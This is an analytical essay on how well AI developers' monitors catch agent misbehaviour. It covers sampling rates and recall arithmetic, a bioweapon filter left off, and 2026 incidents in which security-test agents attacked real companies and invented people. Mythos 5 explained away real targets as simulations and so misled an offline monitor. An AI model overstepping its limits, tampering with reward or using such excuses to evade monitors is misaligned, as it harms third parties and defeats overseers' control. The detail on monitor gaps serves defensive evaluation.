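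Testers may disagree about what counts as a miss. The completion-only monitor's 72% recall is low partly because it missed some cases in which an agent considered a harmful action and then rejected it. Anthropic would still like the monitor to flag the clearer of these cases, but a company that cared only about completed actions could exclude them and report higher recall.

### From a recorded run to a human reader

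Anthropic's August risk report gives the fullest description of monitoring outside the tests, which Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic had moved the full-context monitor to Claude Opus 4.8 but kept roughly the same sampling rates as in April. These rates depend partly on the agent scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task.

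| Internal traffic | Monitor | Share examined |
|---|---|---|
| Steps with extended reasoning, from the most common scaffolds | Completion-only | All |
| Other steps with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Completion-only | 5% |
| Steps that might have an impact, from the most common coding scaffolds | Full-context | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Full-context | 0.2% |
| All traffic | Full-context | 0.02%, not consistently |

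The full-context monitor also examines everything that the completion-only monitor flags. A second stage filters out common kinds of false positive and summarizes the rest to find the most concerning actions. Researchers read about 50 runs a week and escalate some of them.

At a sampling rate of 25%, the full-context monitor can read more than a quarter of runs, because it sees the conversation up to the step it samples. Each further step the agent takes gives it another chance to find an earlier harmful action. If n eligible steps remain, counting the harmful one, the chance that the monitor samples at least one of them is 1 − 0.75^n. That is 25% if the harmful step is the last, 76% if five steps remain and 94% if ten do. A security commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), says that roughly half of the text from agent scaffolds reaches this monitor. At a sampling rate of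 0.2%, the chance of sampling at least one step is only 18% even if a hundred remain.

In April the pipeline covered only a minority of what agents did in sandboxes, because it left out reinforcement learning and most evaluations. Anthropic had separate monitors for training and logged most of these runs, so it could still investigate later. The August pipeline also skips steps in which the agent uses no tools, on the theory that they can't be dangerous. Mowshowitz objects that every output should have at least a small random chance of review, so that none is completely safe from it.

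To be caught, an attack has to survive every stage:

overall recall = share covered × share flagged × share kept by the filter × share escalated by reviewers

In an illustrative example, 1,000 attacks each occur on the last step of a run, and the pipeline covers 25% of them, so the monitor reads 250. It flags 90% of those, or 225, and the filter keeps 60% of the flagged runs, or 135. Reviewers escalate 80% of the remaining runs, or 108, so overall recall is about 11% even though the monitor's own recall is 90%. If coverage were 0.2% and the other rates stayed the same, fewer than one attack in a thousand would be escalated.

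The multiplication is correct only if testers measure each share on the attacks that the previous stage passed on. A filter that does well on obvious attacks may do worse on subtle ones that the monitor barely flagged.

Anthropic has less evidence about the second-stage filter than about its monitors. It didn't evaluate the filter for the February report. In April it placed five attacks from an internal exercise in a day of real traffic, and the filter surfaced four. The 95% confidence interval for four out of five runs from 28% to over 99%. Anthropic tested only the filter that handles the full-context monitor's flags, and said it regularly changed the filters without checking the effect on recall. The filter also failed to surface two real incidents that the monitor had flagged.

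By August, Anthropic had measured more. Mowshowitz calls the first stage's results mostly excellent, but notes that in two tests the second stage lost most of the true positives while cutting false positives about 185-fold. Some cut of this kind is hard to avoid, since in February the monitor produced about 10,000 flags a week and a researcher read about 20 runs along with the summaries. If one of 10,000 flags is a real case, a 185-fold cut leaves about 54 false positives, which is close to what the researchers can now read in a week. But if the filter keeps 60% of real cases, it discards the real one in two weeks out of five on average.

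Reviewers can also miss cases, although the 80% figure for this stage is illustrative and not based on a measurement. Anthropic said in February that employees who approve agents' commands seemed to be weak reviewers, and suggested that they had become less cautious because almost nothing they reviewed was malicious. Researchers who read whole runs that a monitor has already flagged are probably more careful, but most of what they read is also harmless.

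### What GovAI wants companies to report

GovAI criticizes Anthropic for publishing how often its monitors flag constructed attacks but not how often those attacks pass the later filters and reach human review. It concludes that outsiders can't assess the overall effectiveness of offline monitoring at either Anthropic or OpenAI. The April test with five seeded attacks gives some evidence of how often attacks reach human review, but it is too small to support firm conclusions.

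GovAI recommends that companies report the share of model outputs they monitor in each type of deployment, the share of constructed attacks that the pipeline sends to human review, and the share of those that reviewers escalate. An outsider could then do the multiplication above with real values. GovAI also recommends that companies report how long it takes to detect an attack, which matters because an offline monitor can only limit damage that has already begun. Finally, it recommends making constructed attacks similar to the real attacks that might occur, because otherwise the review and escalation shares are not informative.

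Anthropic partly follows the first recommendation by publishing its sampling rates. The last is the hardest to follow, because a developer can't compare constructed attacks with real ones that nobody has seen. It can construct attacks by editing real runs, which keeps the ordinary mess of a working session around them. It can also compare recall on constructed attacks with recall on whatever real misbehavior it has. In April the full-context monitor flagged all the synthetic dangerous runs but only five of seven real ones that staff had picked out as reckless or a security risk. Seven runs is a small sample, and recklessness may look quite different from deliberate sabotage, so even this comparison provides little evidence of how the monitor would do against a scheming model.

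### Anthropic's reasons for relying on its monitors

Anthropic admitted in April that its monitoring pipeline had gaps that an AI that knew enough about its situation could in principle predict, and that there were simple ways to disable the monitoring. It withheld the details so that future models would not learn them from training data or a web search.

Anthropic argued that Mythos Preview probably could not exploit these gaps reliably. When Anthropic asked the model to guess the pipeline's most important weaknesses, its guesses did not include them. Anthropic therefore treated the gaps as roughly equivalent to a fixed reduction in recall. One of the April tests gives this some support. Testers gave models varying amounts of detail about the best human strategy and had them generate attacks, and the monitor scored 14 out of 15. But Anthropic acknowledged that the approach depends heavily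 on obscurity and would work less well if the model's training data contained planted instructions for evading the monitors.

Anthropic also argued that a model that attacked once would probably attack again, giving the pipeline several chances to catch it. For example, if a model has many opportunities and decides on each one independently, the chance of exactly one attack is λe^(−λ), where λ is the expected number of attacks. This chance is highest when λ is 1, at about 37%. So even at that rate, the model is more likely to attack either never or at least twice than exactly once.

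That is correct, but it helps the monitors less than it seems to. In more than half of the remaining 63% of cases, the model never attacks, so there is nothing to catch. If the model does attack, the chance that it attacks only once is 58%, and that chance is higher for a model with a lower attack rate. Anthropic adds that a model would be unlikely to tune its rate so well. A model that attacked much more often would give the monitors many chances to catch it.

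How much repeated attacks help depends on overall recall. At 11% recall, reviewers have an even chance of escalating at least one of six attacks, and a 95% chance of escalating at least one of 26. These figures assume that missing one attack doesn't make the next miss more likely, but Mowshowitz worries that the second stage may lose true positives in predictable patterns.

Both the agents and the monitors are Claude models, so Anthropic also considered whether a monitor might cover for another copy of itself. It ran small tests in which a misaligned monitor would have had reason to overlook bad behavior, and saw nothing concerning, though it said the scenarios were probably not very realistic. For its training monitors and some automated evaluations, researchers spent tens of hours reading records and found few important misses. They chose a substantial minority of the records by random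 sampling or other methods that didn't depend on the models' scores. This review is better evidence than a test with constructed attacks because the records were real, but it covers training and evaluation rather than employees' everyday use of agents.

A staff member at METR, the nonprofit that later helped check OpenAI's monitoring, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring pipeline and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic has fixed some of them and judged none to be as severe as those it already knew about. Mowshowitz at first found this reassuring, then decided it wasn't, because it means Anthropic already knew of worse vulnerabilities.

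METR also reviews Anthropic's risk reports, with access to material that the public doesn't get. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts. METR (2026) agreed overall with Anthropic's later report on Claude Opus 4.6, but doubted that the alignment assessment, which estimates how likely a model is to misbehave, was sensitive enough. METR worried that the model might recognize a test and behave better than usual, and pointed to minor misbehavior that the assessment had missed. If METR is right, Anthropic may be underestimating how many attacks its monitors have to catch.

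### A barrier and a monitor that fail together

Multiplying the shares also assumes that the pipeline is switched on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* quotes the August report's account of a safeguard that was off without anyone noticing. Anthropic uses classifiers to block requests for help with biological weapons, but from May 2025 to April 2026 they blocked nothing on the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging of anything the classifiers would have flagged. About 50,000 people vetted by outside vendors generated around 133 million exchanges during that time.

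This was a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables two safeguards that were assumed to be independent. Suppose a barrier and a detector are each down for 1% of traffic. If the faults are independent, both are down for one exchange in 10,000. But if half of each safeguard's downtime comes from a shared setting, both are down for about one in 200, or 50 times as often. The missing flags also made the traffic look clean.

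Anthropic had kept the conversations, so it could look for misuse afterward. It had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message the contractors had sent, and the model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Anthropic's teams, working on the same platforms, had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the red-teaming conversations chosen at random, and found no clearly concerning misuse. As with OpenAI's red-teaming, the flagged tests show that the review could recognize some harmful requests, but they don't show what share it would recognize.

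Anthropic concluded that it very probably had not increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. But it also said the discovery made it more likely that other, similar gaps existed. Anthropic had not considered the feedback platforms in its February risk report, which it published while the setting was still in place. In August it raised its assessment of the February risk from very low to low.

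A laboratory test with constructed attacks would not have exposed the faulty setting, because the classifiers could have caught every attack in the test and still blocked nothing on the contractors' platforms. To find the fault, someone had to send a harmful request through a contractor's account and check whether it was blocked and logged. The red-teamers were already sending such requests, but for eleven months apparently nobody noticed that the classifiers never responded.

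In the other failure, according to the security commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic neither logged this employee's AI use nor covered it with automated offline monitoring. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents, also unmonitored, with their permission checks turned off. Anthropic discovered what was happening because one of them deleted a large number of jobs.

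Here the barrier may have been missing because of the old instructions and the monitor because of the employee's exemption, but the effect was much the same as if they had shared a cause. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but can't confirm this without a monitoring record. If the agents had quietly copied data instead of deleting jobs, Anthropic might never have found out.

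Anthropic now has blocking controls that would very probably have stopped the agents from skipping the permission checks. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, reported that the company had extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of frontier agents and was building controls to keep employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. After incidents in outside security tests, where it had relied largely on a single layer of defense, Anthropic added a live classifier to its own tests. When the classifier detects an attempt to escape, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The block and the alert depend on the same judgment, so if the classifier misses an attempt, it neither blocks the action nor alerts anyone.

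## How monitors did on the real incidents of 2026

Tests with constructed attacks can't show how well a monitor would catch misbehavior that nobody staged. Two sets of incidents in 2026 provided a little evidence about this, when AI agents working on security exercises reached the open internet and acted against real companies and people. Anthropic later ran its monitors over the records of three incidents and found that its offline monitor would probably have missed the most serious one. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute then closed the openings that the agents had used, so there will be fewer such records to test monitors on in future.

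### Two settings without a barrier

Capture-the-flag exercises test how well a model can attack computer systems. The model tries to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic ran some exercises built by an outside partner, Irregular, and told the models in the prompt that they had no internet access. They did have access, which Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes to a misunderstanding between the two companies, neither of which knew that the machines were online.

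Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in seven runs. In four runs of one exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of the fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used credentials that one of those systems leaked to enter a security company's database. An internal research model broke into another company's application but stopped once it recognized that the company was unrelated to the exercise. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon an exercise it could no longer solve, but a fault in the test software prevented it from quitting, and it went on to break into an outside organization's machine.

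The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had deliberately given its agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the agents needed to download tools and that AISI wanted to test them under the conditions a capable human attacker would have. AISI ran one exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

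None of these agents had to break out of a sandbox to reach the internet. The models also ran without the filters that normally block hacking, because the testers wanted to see their full abilities, and no live monitor stopped them.

### How the incidents came to light

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had exploited an unknown software flaw to leave an isolated test and had entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Because of this disclosure, Anthropic began searching 141,006 of its own runs on July 23, all of them runs in which a model could have reached the internet. By July 24 it had identified three incidents, the earliest from April. Anthropic managed to reach two of the three affected organizations, and neither had noticed anything.

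This search relied on an AI agent and missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found the set in August, while assembling records to share with METR for an independent review. It contained the fourth incident, which had happened in January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records from evaluations, training and other sources. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million records that a first pass had flagged for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses. The scan found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

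The wider scan is better evidence than the first search because it didn't depend on anyone knowing which exercises were online. But Anthropic had only four known incidents to check it against, and finding all four shows only that recall is at least about 47%, with 95% confidence. Anthropic also knew about these four when it designed the scan. And the first pass might have missed an agent that did damage without touching the internet, for instance by deleting jobs on an internal cluster.

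AISI found its incident much sooner. The unsanctioned activity began on July 25, and on July 28 AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team running the evaluation started reading the agent's record within minutes, found malicious code the agent had proposed, and shut down every run within an hour of the alert. AISI discovered the rest by reviewing all 122 runs.

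The alarm went off because one agent happened to use Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub, the site that hosted the software project. If that was the only alert, AISI's general monitoring flagged one of the ten runs in which agents misbehaved. An agent that used only ordinary web connections might have carried on until the exercise ended. AISI has therefore looked for older cases too, and had scanned around 40,000 past transcripts for similar behavior by the time iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

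### Running the monitors over the records

Replay means running a detector over the record of a past incident to see whether the detector would have flagged it. The misbehavior is real, and the test puts nobody at further risk. Anthropic used replay to test several monitors on the first three incidents.

| Monitor | Opus 4.7 | Mythos 5 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline monitor | Caught, flagging about 50% of actions during the attack | Probably missed, flagging about 1% of actions | Caught |
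| Auto mode's live monitor | Would have denied 55% of actions | Would have denied 66% | Would have denied 7% |
| Filters against hacking, shown only the agent's actions | Flagged over 40% of turns | Flagged over 40% | Flagged over 40% |
| New live monitors, built after the incidents | Caught | Caught | Caught |

The offline monitor here is the one from Anthropic's August risk report, including its second-stage filter. It flagged about 1% of the roughly 1,880 actions in the Mythos 5 run, which would be about 19 flags, and one is enough if somebody reads it. But when Anthropic measured an earlier version of the monitor in April, it also flagged about 1% of ordinary internal traffic. At that rate, an attack on a real company would be flagged no more often than ordinary work. In everyday use, the monitor would also have examined only a sample of the steps.

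The monitor missed the attack because Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that the internet it had reached was a simulation. The monitor treated this as true and classified the actions as permitted. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the user's messages, the commands and their results, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions.

This complicates Guan and colleagues' finding that monitors do better when they can read an agent's reasoning. Mythos 5 wrote down its plan and an excuse for it. In the internal research model's incident, however, the reasoning helped. The monitor flagged the incident only because the model had noted in its reasoning that it was causing harm. Without that reasoning, the monitor flagged nothing. Anthropic suggests that the commands and results alone may not have shown that anyone was being harmed.

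A company could run the monitor twice, with and without the reasoning, and review any run that either version flags. On these records, that would have caught all three incidents. If each version flags 1% of ordinary traffic, the two together would flag up to 2%. But anyone proposing this rule now already knows which version failed on which incident, so catching these three doesn't test whether the rule would work on new ones.

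### Why the agent's own account was poor evidence

Anthropic investigated how far Mythos 5's statements about a simulation could be trusted. It showed separate copies of the model each command result from the incident in isolation and asked whether the result came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the results to be real. During the incident, the model had clearly treated new evidence as real only three times, after about 1% of its actions. It could recognize the signs of a real system but mostly explained them away once it had committed to a plan.

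Anthropic also restarted the model from a point just before it decided to publish the package, and edited the record to make the environment look more real. The share of continuations in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. The model stopped trying to publish the package by its original route only when the record included an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet.

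So the statements were weak evidence about what the model would do, but the monitor relied on them to decide whether the model's actions were acceptable. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues found much the same when they rebuilt AISI's exercise as a simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that the people it targeted were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models produced similar results, and the researchers warn that such justifications could make monitoring harder.

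Auto mode's monitor had made similar mistakes about the user's consent. A better monitor would have to check the agent's claims against the rest of the record. Anthropic says it is making its offline monitoring more robust to biased reasoning, and has meanwhile added another offline classifier for incidents like these.

### What auto mode would have changed

Auto mode turns to the user after three refusals in a row. If the chance of refusal is p for each action and the refusals are independent, the average number of actions before the third refusal in a row is:

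(1 − p³) / (p³ × (1 − p))

That is about 7 actions at Mythos 5's rate of 66%, about 11 at Opus 4.7's 55%, and more than 3,000 at the internal model's 7%. The separate limit of twenty refusals in a session would stop the internal model sooner, after about 290 actions, but the model could do a lot of damage in that time. Real refusals probably come in clusters, which would shorten the waits.

These rates come from runs without auto mode, so Anthropic also ran a limited number of experiments in which the models continued from points where auto mode would have blocked them. Mythos 5 often tried a similar action and was blocked again, but it made only simple changes and no sophisticated attempt to defeat the monitor. Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack on the real company and went back to looking around. The internal model rarely continued attacking after a block, but auto mode would have blocked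 it only a few times. Anthropic thinks there would have been few blocks because the model's run looked unusually like a normal capture-the-flag exercise, which the monitor is instructed not to block.

The filters against hacking have a different weakness, which is that they would also stop harmless exercises. They react to the opening instructions, which describe an offensive exercise, so they would have ended all three runs almost at once. If they stopped all 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first search, they would catch the six in which a model attacked someone real, but with a precision of about one in 23,500. Testers therefore leave them off in security evaluations. Anthropic also tried scoring the actions without the instructions, and the filters still flagged more than 40% of the turns in each run, including many before the model had reached the internet. The hacking at that stage was permitted,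 so those flags don't show whether a filter can distinguish a real target from a simulated one.

### How much three incidents can show

Anthropic's new live monitors did best, and the company reports that they catch the behavior reliably. But Anthropic built them after the incidents, to detect a model that probes its test environment or unexpectedly gets online. A developer who knows what happened can keep adjusting a monitor until it catches the known cases. With thirty incidents, Anthropic could have used half to build the monitors and the rest to test them, but with only three, it would have had almost none left for testing.

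Three incidents would have been too few to estimate recall precisely, even if they had been fresh. By the zero-miss bound used earlier, catching all three shows only that recall exceeds 37%. The offline monitor, which Anthropic had not designed around these incidents, caught two of the three, so the 95% confidence interval for its recall is 9% to 99%.

Counting actions makes the sample look larger than it is. Mythos 5's run alone has about 1,880 actions, but a monitor that accepts the agent's excuse at one step is likely to accept it at the next. The four Opus 4.7 runs are also nearly one case, because in all four the model attacked the same company after making the same mistake.

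Anthropic's method of restarting a model from a point in a real record has this limitation too. It can produce hundreds of continuations, and they have a more realistic beginning than an invented attack. Suppose a developer makes 100 continuations from each of three incidents and runs a monitor on them. If outcomes within an incident have a correlation of ρ, the 300 continuations are worth about this many independent cases:

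300 / (1 + 99 × ρ)

With a correlation of 0.5, that is about six. Even an infinite number of continuations from each incident would be worth only six, so the developer needs more incidents to learn much more.

### Simulated replicas

Developers can build replicas of an incident instead. Anthropic used an AI auditor to set the scene for the tested model and make up the results of its commands. In one scenario, the tested model could get the flag only by going outside the stated limits of the exercise, onto a realistic but simulated internet. Anthropic counted a run as severely harmful if the model did something like fake an identity, plant a malicious file, deceive a person or break into a third party's system. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of 150 runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 did so in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%.

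Anthropic built the replicas to compare models, but the records from the replicas could also be used to test monitors. Mythos 5 alone produced 123 harmful runs. If a monitor flagged all of them, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate for such runs would be 2.4%. Getting a bound that low from real incidents would take more than a hundred of them.

The bound would apply only to the replicas. In every harmful replica run, the model said it believed the scene was fake in some way, and it was right, which is an important difference from real harmful runs. In 76% of Mythos 5's harmful runs, it treated the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24%, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but explained away the people it met as bots or actors. Replicas sometimes contain signs that they are fake. For example, a language model writes their messages, and the messages can read that way.

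This makes it hard to score a monitor. If the monitor reads a replica's record, correctly concludes that nobody real was involved and raises no flag, it has arguably missed nothing. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behavior as important evidence even when the model reasons that it is in a simulation. The same approach makes sense for monitors, because Anthropic's offline monitor accepted the simulation excuse in the real incident, when it was false. A monitor that accepts it in a replica has the weakness the test is supposed to find. Replicas are therefore quite a good test of whether the excuse can mislead a monitor, but a poor test of how a monitor would do on an agent that believed the harm was real and went ahead.

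The rates in replicas can't be applied to ordinary work either. The auditor tries to provoke bad behavior, so the rates are probably higher than a fixed test would give, and Anthropic doesn't know how often agents meet an impossible task or unclear permission in deployment. For the newer models, the rates could instead be too low. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether these models behaved better because of improved training or because they knew they were in a test. If they knew, replicas will contain fewer harmful runs than real situations would, and perhaps different ones.

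Replicas also produce fewer examples of misbehavior as models improve. In another set of scenarios, the model could finish an ordinary coding task only by testing or breaking the limits of a simulated sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to do this in about 60% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in almost none. A developer that wanted records of Mythos 5.1 crossing a sandbox boundary would get very few, even from scenarios designed to produce them.

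### A model trained to misbehave

A developer whose ordinary models won't misbehave in a test can train one that does. Anthropic further trained an Opus-class model in 80 real training environments known to be vulnerable to reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by cheating instead of doing the task. The resulting model was strongly motivated to score well and willing to do harm to achieve that. In simulations, it broke out of its sandbox, attacked internal and external systems, tampered with its own reward and repeatedly tried to evade safety monitoring.

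In a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face, this model carried out the attack in 38% of runs. None of the eight ordinary Claude models that Anthropic tested did so. Someone testing a monitor could therefore get a steady supply of cases from this model but none from the others.

The method has the advantage that the model has to work out its own attack, as a real misaligned agent would. The training environments were also real ones that Anthropic had used or had meant to use, so the same cause of misbehavior could arise by accident.

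But the model's motive determines what its records look like. Anthropic describes the model as seeking high scores, whereas Mythos 5 read evidence in a biased way during its incident. A monitor might easily recognize an agent that reasons openly about its grader, yet accept another agent's sincere-sounding statement that nothing around it is real. As in the replicas, another language model also made up the output of every command. The share of this model's attacks that a monitor flags would show whether the monitor can catch one kind of misaligned agent. A developer would need several such models, with different faults, to test whether the result holds more widely.

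### Leaving an opening on purpose

AISI's evaluation produced far more real cases per run than Anthropic's. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 21% of its runs in AISI's evaluation, so about 280 runs would yield the 59 cases needed to show a recall of 95%. Anthropic's first search found six cases in 141,006 runs, and at that rate it would take about 1.4 million runs to yield 59. The comparison is rough because the models and exercises differed, and many of the runs that Anthropic searched may have had no opening to find. It still suggests that how often cases occur depends strongly on the barrier.

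AISI gave its agents internet access to measure their hacking ability, not to test monitors. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and says it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough. Its results still show the risks a company would have to accept if it lowered a barrier to collect real cases. The agents deceived strangers, sent them harmful files and left instructions that later agents found and used. In several cases, according to AISI, the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance, and the people who had to be vigilant had not agreed to take part.

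A tester could lower the barrier and rely on a live monitor to prevent harm. Anthropic's rules for outside partners allow something close to this. They require isolation from the internet by default, but where an evaluation needs access, Anthropic and the partner will try to determine whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that leaves its permitted scope. This condition is reasonable for safety, but they need to know the monitor's recall before they allow internet access, and evidence about its recall on real cases comes mainly from runs that already have access. In practice, they would have to rely on replays, replicas and constructed attacks.

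Partial access may be a better compromise. AISI is building fine-grained network controls that can permit the connections an exercise needs and refuse others. These controls can record each refusal, so testers would at least see that an agent had tried to leave. But as with any blocked attempt, they wouldn't see what the agent would have done next.

### How the response reduced the supply of real cases

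Anthropic paused its security evaluations and resumed them under new rules. The default is now a hardened sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model, and testers must verify this before every evaluation. They must also let the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox first, check that the exercise has a solution, state what is in scope and run a monitor that can end the exercise. Prompts should tell the model not to use the internet, rather than that there is no internet.

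AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a similar response. AISI paused its highest-risk security evaluations, tightened internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and changed how it designs the exercises. It was ready to resume most of its work around the start of October. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's security tests.

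In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described more real cases, in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to get data that required a token or a fee, exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic considers these much less severe than the summer's incidents and says they had minimal impact. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic then cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

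Milder cases like these are useful for testing a monitor because they do little harm. They also look more like everyday work than an attack on a company does, so they may be harder for a monitor to recognize. Internal evaluations will stop producing such cases once they are cut off from the live web, but employees' ordinary use of agents will still produce some.

The changes reduce the number of real cases at several points at once. The number that run to completion in a year is roughly:

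complete cases = runs × share with an opening × share in which the agent uses it × share that the live monitor doesn't stop

Suppose a company makes 100,000 runs a year with no live monitor, 1% of them have an unintended opening, and agents misuse one in five of those openings. That gives 200 complete cases a year. Now suppose that better checks leave an opening in only 0.01% of runs, clearer instructions and better training cut misuse to 5%, and a live monitor stops 90% of what remains. The company can then expect one complete case every twenty years. These changes reduce the number of cases by factors of 100, 4 and 10 respectively, or 4,000 in total.

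Clearer instructions have the least certain effect of these. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when Anthropic inserted a reminder of the permitted scope immediately before its next step, but only 40% of the time when three of the model's own turns came in between. A rule at the start of a run of more than a thousand actions may therefore have less effect than testers hope, and the company will probably depend more on isolation and the live monitor.

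The live monitor's own records leave out the attempts it missed. An offline monitor that reads every run could in principle find them, but probably not if the same excuses mislead both monitors.

### The case for closing the openings anyway

The harm the agents did is enough to justify the tighter barriers. The Opus 4.7 runs reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's production data, and in one run the model deleted a user's account. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, so the remedy was known and fairly easy to apply. Better models would not have been enough, given how often Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still took severe actions in the replicas. AISI (2026) also argues that evaluation environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

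The openings also revealed little about monitors relative to the harm they caused. Even if a monitor caught all three incidents, Anthropic would need it to catch another 56 in a row to show a recall of 95%, and each would mean another intrusion into somebody's systems. Anthropic would also have to find those incidents, and it had taken about seven months to find the one from January.

The company still loses useful evidence when it prevents such incidents. Anthropic had tested its offline monitor on many constructed attacks before the incidents, but a single real run exposed its weakness to a sincere-looking excuse. Anthropic's pre-release tests had also missed the underlying problem, because they never included a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its limits. Anthropic has since added such tests, so it can keep checking for this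 problem with internet access closed off. But the next weakness of this kind may not resemble anything in the tests, and with good isolation it could go unnoticed for much longer.

An outside review may find some of what remains undiscovered in the existing records. Anthropic signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of its four incidents, initially for eight weeks. The agreement gives METR access to records from outside the incident period and to employees who may share confidential information. AISI also planned a review with METR. No METR report on the incidents appears to have come out by early December 2026. METR did publish *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) in October, but it covers Anthropic's August risk report and relies only on that document. The investigation has already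 helped, since Anthropic found its fourth incident only because it was gathering records for METR.

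## Network intrusion detection behind firewalls

AI developers spent much of 2026 closing unintended routes to the internet, which most organizations had done for their own networks long before. A firewall stands between a network and the internet and refuses connections that its rules don't allow. An intrusion detection system examines traffic for signs of an attack, often by comparing it with patterns from known attacks, called signatures. When the firewall refuses a connection, the attacker can't send the part of the attack that the detector could recognize, so the detector has fewer attacks to detect.

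### What reaches a sensor

Most internet services use TCP, a protocol in which two computers set up a connection before they exchange data. One computer sends a short packet to request a connection, and it sends content, such as an attack or a request for a web page, only after the other computer answers. If a firewall drops the first packet, the attacker's computer gets no answer and never sends the attack.

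*The Internet Motion Sensor* (Bailey, Cooke and colleagues, 2005) uses Blaster to show what a sensor misses if it never answers incoming traffic. Blaster was a worm (a program that spreads itself from computer to computer) that attacked Windows machines in August 2003. Such a sensor records only Blaster's requests to connect, which look like anyone else's requests to the same service. Slammer, another 2003 worm, used UDP, a protocol that needs no connection setup, so even a sensor that never answers would receive the whole worm in the first packet.

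What a sensor can record therefore depends on the protocol as well as on which side of the firewall it sits.

| Traffic | Sensor outside the firewall | Sensor inside the firewall |
|---|---|---|
| TCP attack on a blocked service | Opening packet only | Nothing |
| Single-packet UDP attack on a blocked service | Whole attack | Nothing |
| Attack on a permitted service | Whole attack | Whole attack |
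| Attack by one inside machine on another | Nothing | Whole attack, if it crosses the sensor's part of the network |

Comparing the two sensors is a good test of the firewall. If the outside sensor records 100,000 unwanted requests in a month and only 200 of them reach the inside sensor, the firewall stopped 99.8%. But the comparison doesn't show how many of those 200 the detector would recognize as attacks. The 99,800 blocked requests can't show this either, because most of them have no content to run the detector on. Moving the detector outside would mostly add alarms about attempts that the firewall blocks anyway. A sandbox's log of refused actions usually contains a little more information, since it records at least the command that the agent tried to run.

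### Decoys that answer

Defenders can see the content of an attack only if a machine answers the attacker's request, preferably one that holds nothing valuable. A honeypot is a computer that defenders set up to be attacked so that they can watch what the attacker does. Similarly, a planted credential is a password or key that nobody has a legitimate reason to use, and it alerts defenders when somebody tries it.

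Bailey and colleagues' Internet Motion Sensor was a simple decoy that covered 28 blocks of unused internet addresses at 18 sites, including service providers, large companies and universities. The smallest block had 128 addresses, and the largest had about one in 256 of all addresses then possible. Whichever service a caller requested, the system sent only the reply that completes a connection, without imitating the service, and recorded what came next. That reply was enough to get the Blaster worm to send its attack and attempt a follow-up connection.

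The responder's replies made the evidence much better. It was not yet running when Blaster broke out, so the researchers had only connection requests to work from. In one week they counted more than 286,000 addresses that behaved like infected machines. By July 2004 they could count only machines that sent the attack and then a sequence of commands specific to Blaster. They found between 100 and 350 of these in each five-minute period. The two figures can't be compared directly because they cover different periods, but other programs probing the same service could have inflated only the first.

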